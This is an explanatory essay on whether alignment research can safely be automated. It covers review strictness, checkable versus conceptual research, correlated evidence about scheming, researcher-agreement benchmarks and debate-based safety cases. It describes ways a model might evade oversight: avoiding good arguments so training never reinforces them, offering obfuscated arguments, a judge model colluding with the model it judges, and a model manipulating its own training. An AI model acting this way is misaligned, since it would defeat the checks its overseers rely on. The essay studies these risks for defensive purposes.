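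He added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because an AI can always produce more. Suppose an AI submits 100,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound. Reviewers who accept 90% of the sound proposals and 1% of the others get 90 sound proposals and 999 unsound ones. Stricter reviewers, who accept half the sound proposals but only one in 10,000 of the others, get 50 sound and about 10 unsound. The stricter reviewers can ask for more proposals to make up for the sound ones they rejected, but doing the same wouldn't improve the lenient reviewers' ratio of sound to unsound proposals. That ratio will probably get worse if the AI trains on their decisions.

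### Carlsmith's case for checkable research first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He would first automate the work that experiments or formal methods can check. He thinks much of this work resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Progress in it is harder to judge than on tasks where success means raising a single number, but people tend to find the mistakes.

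He contrasts this with what he calls conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it because experiments and formal methods don't help much. The label refers to how people can check the work, not how much thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count in his sense because physicists could test its predictions.

Under Carlsmith's plan, AI systems would first do a lot of checkable research, including research on how to evaluate everything else. They could test methods of supervising AI, study how training generalises to new situations, and develop tools for detecting scheming. Anthropic's automated researchers, which reduced ten known failures on small models, did this kind of checkable work.

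Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. When you read a colleague's paper, you usually know that the colleague was trying to get it right. You have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so you have to rely more on the paper itself. The defences for elliptic curves focused instead on the process. Cryptographers couldn't learn much about hidden weaknesses by examining a coefficient, so they asked how its author had chosen it.

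He is somewhat reassured that companies need to solve the same evaluation problems to automate other sciences, and will spend money on them. But he worries that the solutions could come too late for alignment, and that mistakes in other fields usually do less harm.

A reader of the essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual insight. The reader had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, roughly one millisecond and ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The reader thought one experiment had not measured what the experimenters believed it had. Carlsmith replied that people could test such an explanation if an AI suggested it, for example that the chemical leaves the gap between nerve cells well before the cells reabsorb it. The reader answered that people can check an idea the AI says is missing,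 but not its assurance that nothing is missing.

That is a serious problem for safety arguments, because concluding that a system is safe partly means concluding that nothing important is missing. *Automation collapse* describes a related difficulty with letting an AI run the research while people only test the results. Testing alone would not make people as confident as they would be in a method they had designed. They would also have to work out afterwards what the AI did and why the result should be safe, or have good reason to trust the whole arrangement.

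### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI agents will do well on work with clear criteria, but worry about the judgements that connect this work to a conclusion about safety. Human researchers also make such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to give up the idea.

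They give five reasons why errors could be harder to find in an AI's research than in a person's, even if the AI isn't scheming:

- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Some of an AI's mistakes won't resemble human ones, so reviewers won't think to look for them.
- Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce far more research than people do, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes connections between results harder to trace.
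- A solution for very capable AI may depend on concepts, or on patterns learned from huge amounts of data, that people can't follow at all.

In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Nobody yet understood the proof, but proof checkers had confirmed every step. People who can't follow a safety argument have no such checker to use instead.

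AI agents could also begin to invent the measures people use to judge alignment. Any flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it. Reviewers could then find each study competently done and still be misled by all of them.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but nobody has yet compared the rates of undetected errors in alignment research done by AI and by humans. Such a comparison would be difficult because someone would first have to find the errors that earlier reviewers missed.

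### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can go wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten papers is good evidence that the successor isn't scheming.

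An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before reading the papers you think there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming. A harmless model passes every test. If the shared theory is right, each test independently has a 50% chance of missing a schemer. If the theory is wrong, which you think is 20% likely, every test misses a schemer.

Each test taken alone therefore misses a schemer with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$. If you treat the ten papers as independent, the chance that a schemer passes all ten tests is $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to

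$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.006}{0.1 \times 0.006 + 0.9} \approx 0.07\%.$$

But the theory is right or wrong for all ten papers at once. The chance that a schemer passes every test is really $0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2 \approx 0.2008$, so the correct probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2008}{0.1 \times 0.2008 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

This is more than 30 times higher, even though nobody misreported anything. Ten more papers of the same kind would leave the figure at 2.2%, but one paper that doesn't depend on the theory and has the same 50% chance of catching a schemer would cut it to 1.1%.

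In the example, you know what the papers have in common, but a real team may not. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are. With two random bits and their XOR, for example, any two of the three values are independent of each other, but those two together determine the third. The dependence between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out fails at the same time.

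A team that asks an agent to pick the few papers that matter most has to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents periodically run a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. People could read those studies carefully, and fewer studies would mean fewer hidden dependencies. Engineers who write safety cases for other industries already diagram how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which may help with known dependencies.

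### How far researchers agree

Anthropic has started to measure the judgement such decisions need. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers separately scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

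Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues about 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only judgements that people felt strongly confident about. Both figures compare researchers with those in the other discussion pair, so the gain doesn't simply come from partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements arose because somebody misread a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work. Part of the gain also came from counting only confident judgements, which removed doubtful cases.

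For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that researchers agree on 77% of these pairs, but this estimate often compares scores from two different people, each of whom scored only one of the proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both. All 92 pairs are relatively easy to compare, so a team choosing between two good proposals should expect less agreement.

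The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and almost every model's score was statistically hard to distinguish from chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

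Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, and each researcher finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77.$$

This equation has two solutions, $q \approx 0.87$ and $q \approx 0.13$, because researchers who are right 87% of the time would agree with each other as often as researchers who are right 13% of the time. The researchers' experience makes the higher figure far more plausible, but their rate of agreement doesn't favor either one. If they also share mistaken assumptions, agreement will overstate their accuracy. To measure that accuracy, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many pairs and see which one they learned more from.

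Good presentation is an even worse guide to a proposal's merit. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, written by six language models from the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which texts were by AI thought the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The benchmark also gives higher scores to proposals that resemble what researchers chose to do, so an AI that was right when a whole field was wrong would score lower for it.

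### Specifications of an AI's values

Agreement matters in a different way for a written specification of values, because experiments can't settle some of its content, such as how an assistant should weigh one person's privacy against another's safety. The author has to choose which rule takes priority when two conflict, which examples to include, and how broadly a word like "harm" applies. Strict criteria removed such choices for elliptic curves, but they can't do so here because the choices are the content of the document.

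Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is a specification of this kind written in ordinary language. The company said it had asked earlier Claude models and outside experts for comments while writing it. Anthropic's staff decided what the document would say, so they were consulting AI models rather than adopting a specification that an AI had designed.

This division of labour also makes sense when the adviser is untrusted. If an AI points out that two rules contradict each other in some situation, anyone can check by reading the rules, but if it writes the whole document, reviewers have to notice what it left out.

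### Debate as adversarial review

In cryptography, people who gain from breaking a design do much of the reviewing. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to give AI systems the same incentive. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. To save the judge from reading everything, the debaters break the answer into smaller claims, choose one they disagree about, and repeat the process on that claim until they reach one short enough for a person to judge.

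Suppose an AI argues that a new training method will keep a model honest. Its opponent might attack the claim that a test on small models applies to large ones, and then focus on a supporting claim, that large models recognise tests as rarely as small ones do. The judge rules only on this last claim. If both sides play well, an AI with a weak argument should expect to lose wherever its opponent attacks, so it does better to answer honestly from the start.

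In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on this. They imagine an AI that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two, sends out a report, and the developers reset the data centre. Their safety case needs four claims:

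1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An AI that plays the game this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small after deployment.
4. The setting is one in which so few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. One problem for the first claim is that a model might avoid certain good arguments throughout training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody can reliably show that this hasn't happened.

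The second claim has several gaps. A debater can offer an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is flawed even though neither can find the flaw. For example, a thousand-step calculation that gives an impossible answer must contain at least one wrong step, but the opponent may have no practical way to find it. The same group has designed a version of debate meant to make this a losing strategy. It works only on questions where small errors in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer, and the group doesn't yet know how to show that a question meets this condition.

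Judges can also make systematic mistakes on the short claims they see. An argument might use "honest" in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss the switch. Some true conclusions, such as a good researcher's instincts about what will work, may also be hard to defend step by step. Experiments up to 2025 found that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text only they can read. That benefit had not carried over to cases where the debaters knew little or nothing more than the judge. Debates about a theory of alignment may often be of this second kind, though a debater could still reason better than the judge.

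The last two claims hold only where a few errors are acceptable, which isn't true of the decision to release a much more powerful AI. Buhl and colleagues say that continued training can't protect against a single disastrous mistake. For important outputs, such as the AI's final report, they would hold several debates and use the output only if it passed all of them. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, five would let through one flaw in 100,000. But all five will miss a flaw that the model can't recognise or that people can't judge. A misleading report could also pass if every statement in it were true, since the debates would mostly check for false statements.

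Shared flaws are a particular risk because the debaters are usually versions of one model. The rival teams in the AES competition had different training, different employers and reputations to gain, while two copies of a model told to disagree have only the incentive that training gives them. To save human time, developers would also train a model to imitate the human judge, and that model might collude with the one it is judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but aren't sure the test would work on a very capable model.

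Bowkis and colleagues raise a further problem with using debate on whole safety assessments. Debate suits arguments in which the conclusion follows from each step, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other. In the ten-paper example, a judge could rule correctly on every paper and still get an answer 30 times too low by multiplying the results as if they were independent.

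Human review of alignment research is not a strong alternative at present. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite any such check could be as high as 28%. Cryptographers found many of their worst mistakes through outside attempts to break their claims. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how well review works by hiding errors in a body of research and seeing which ones AI-assisted reviewers can find.
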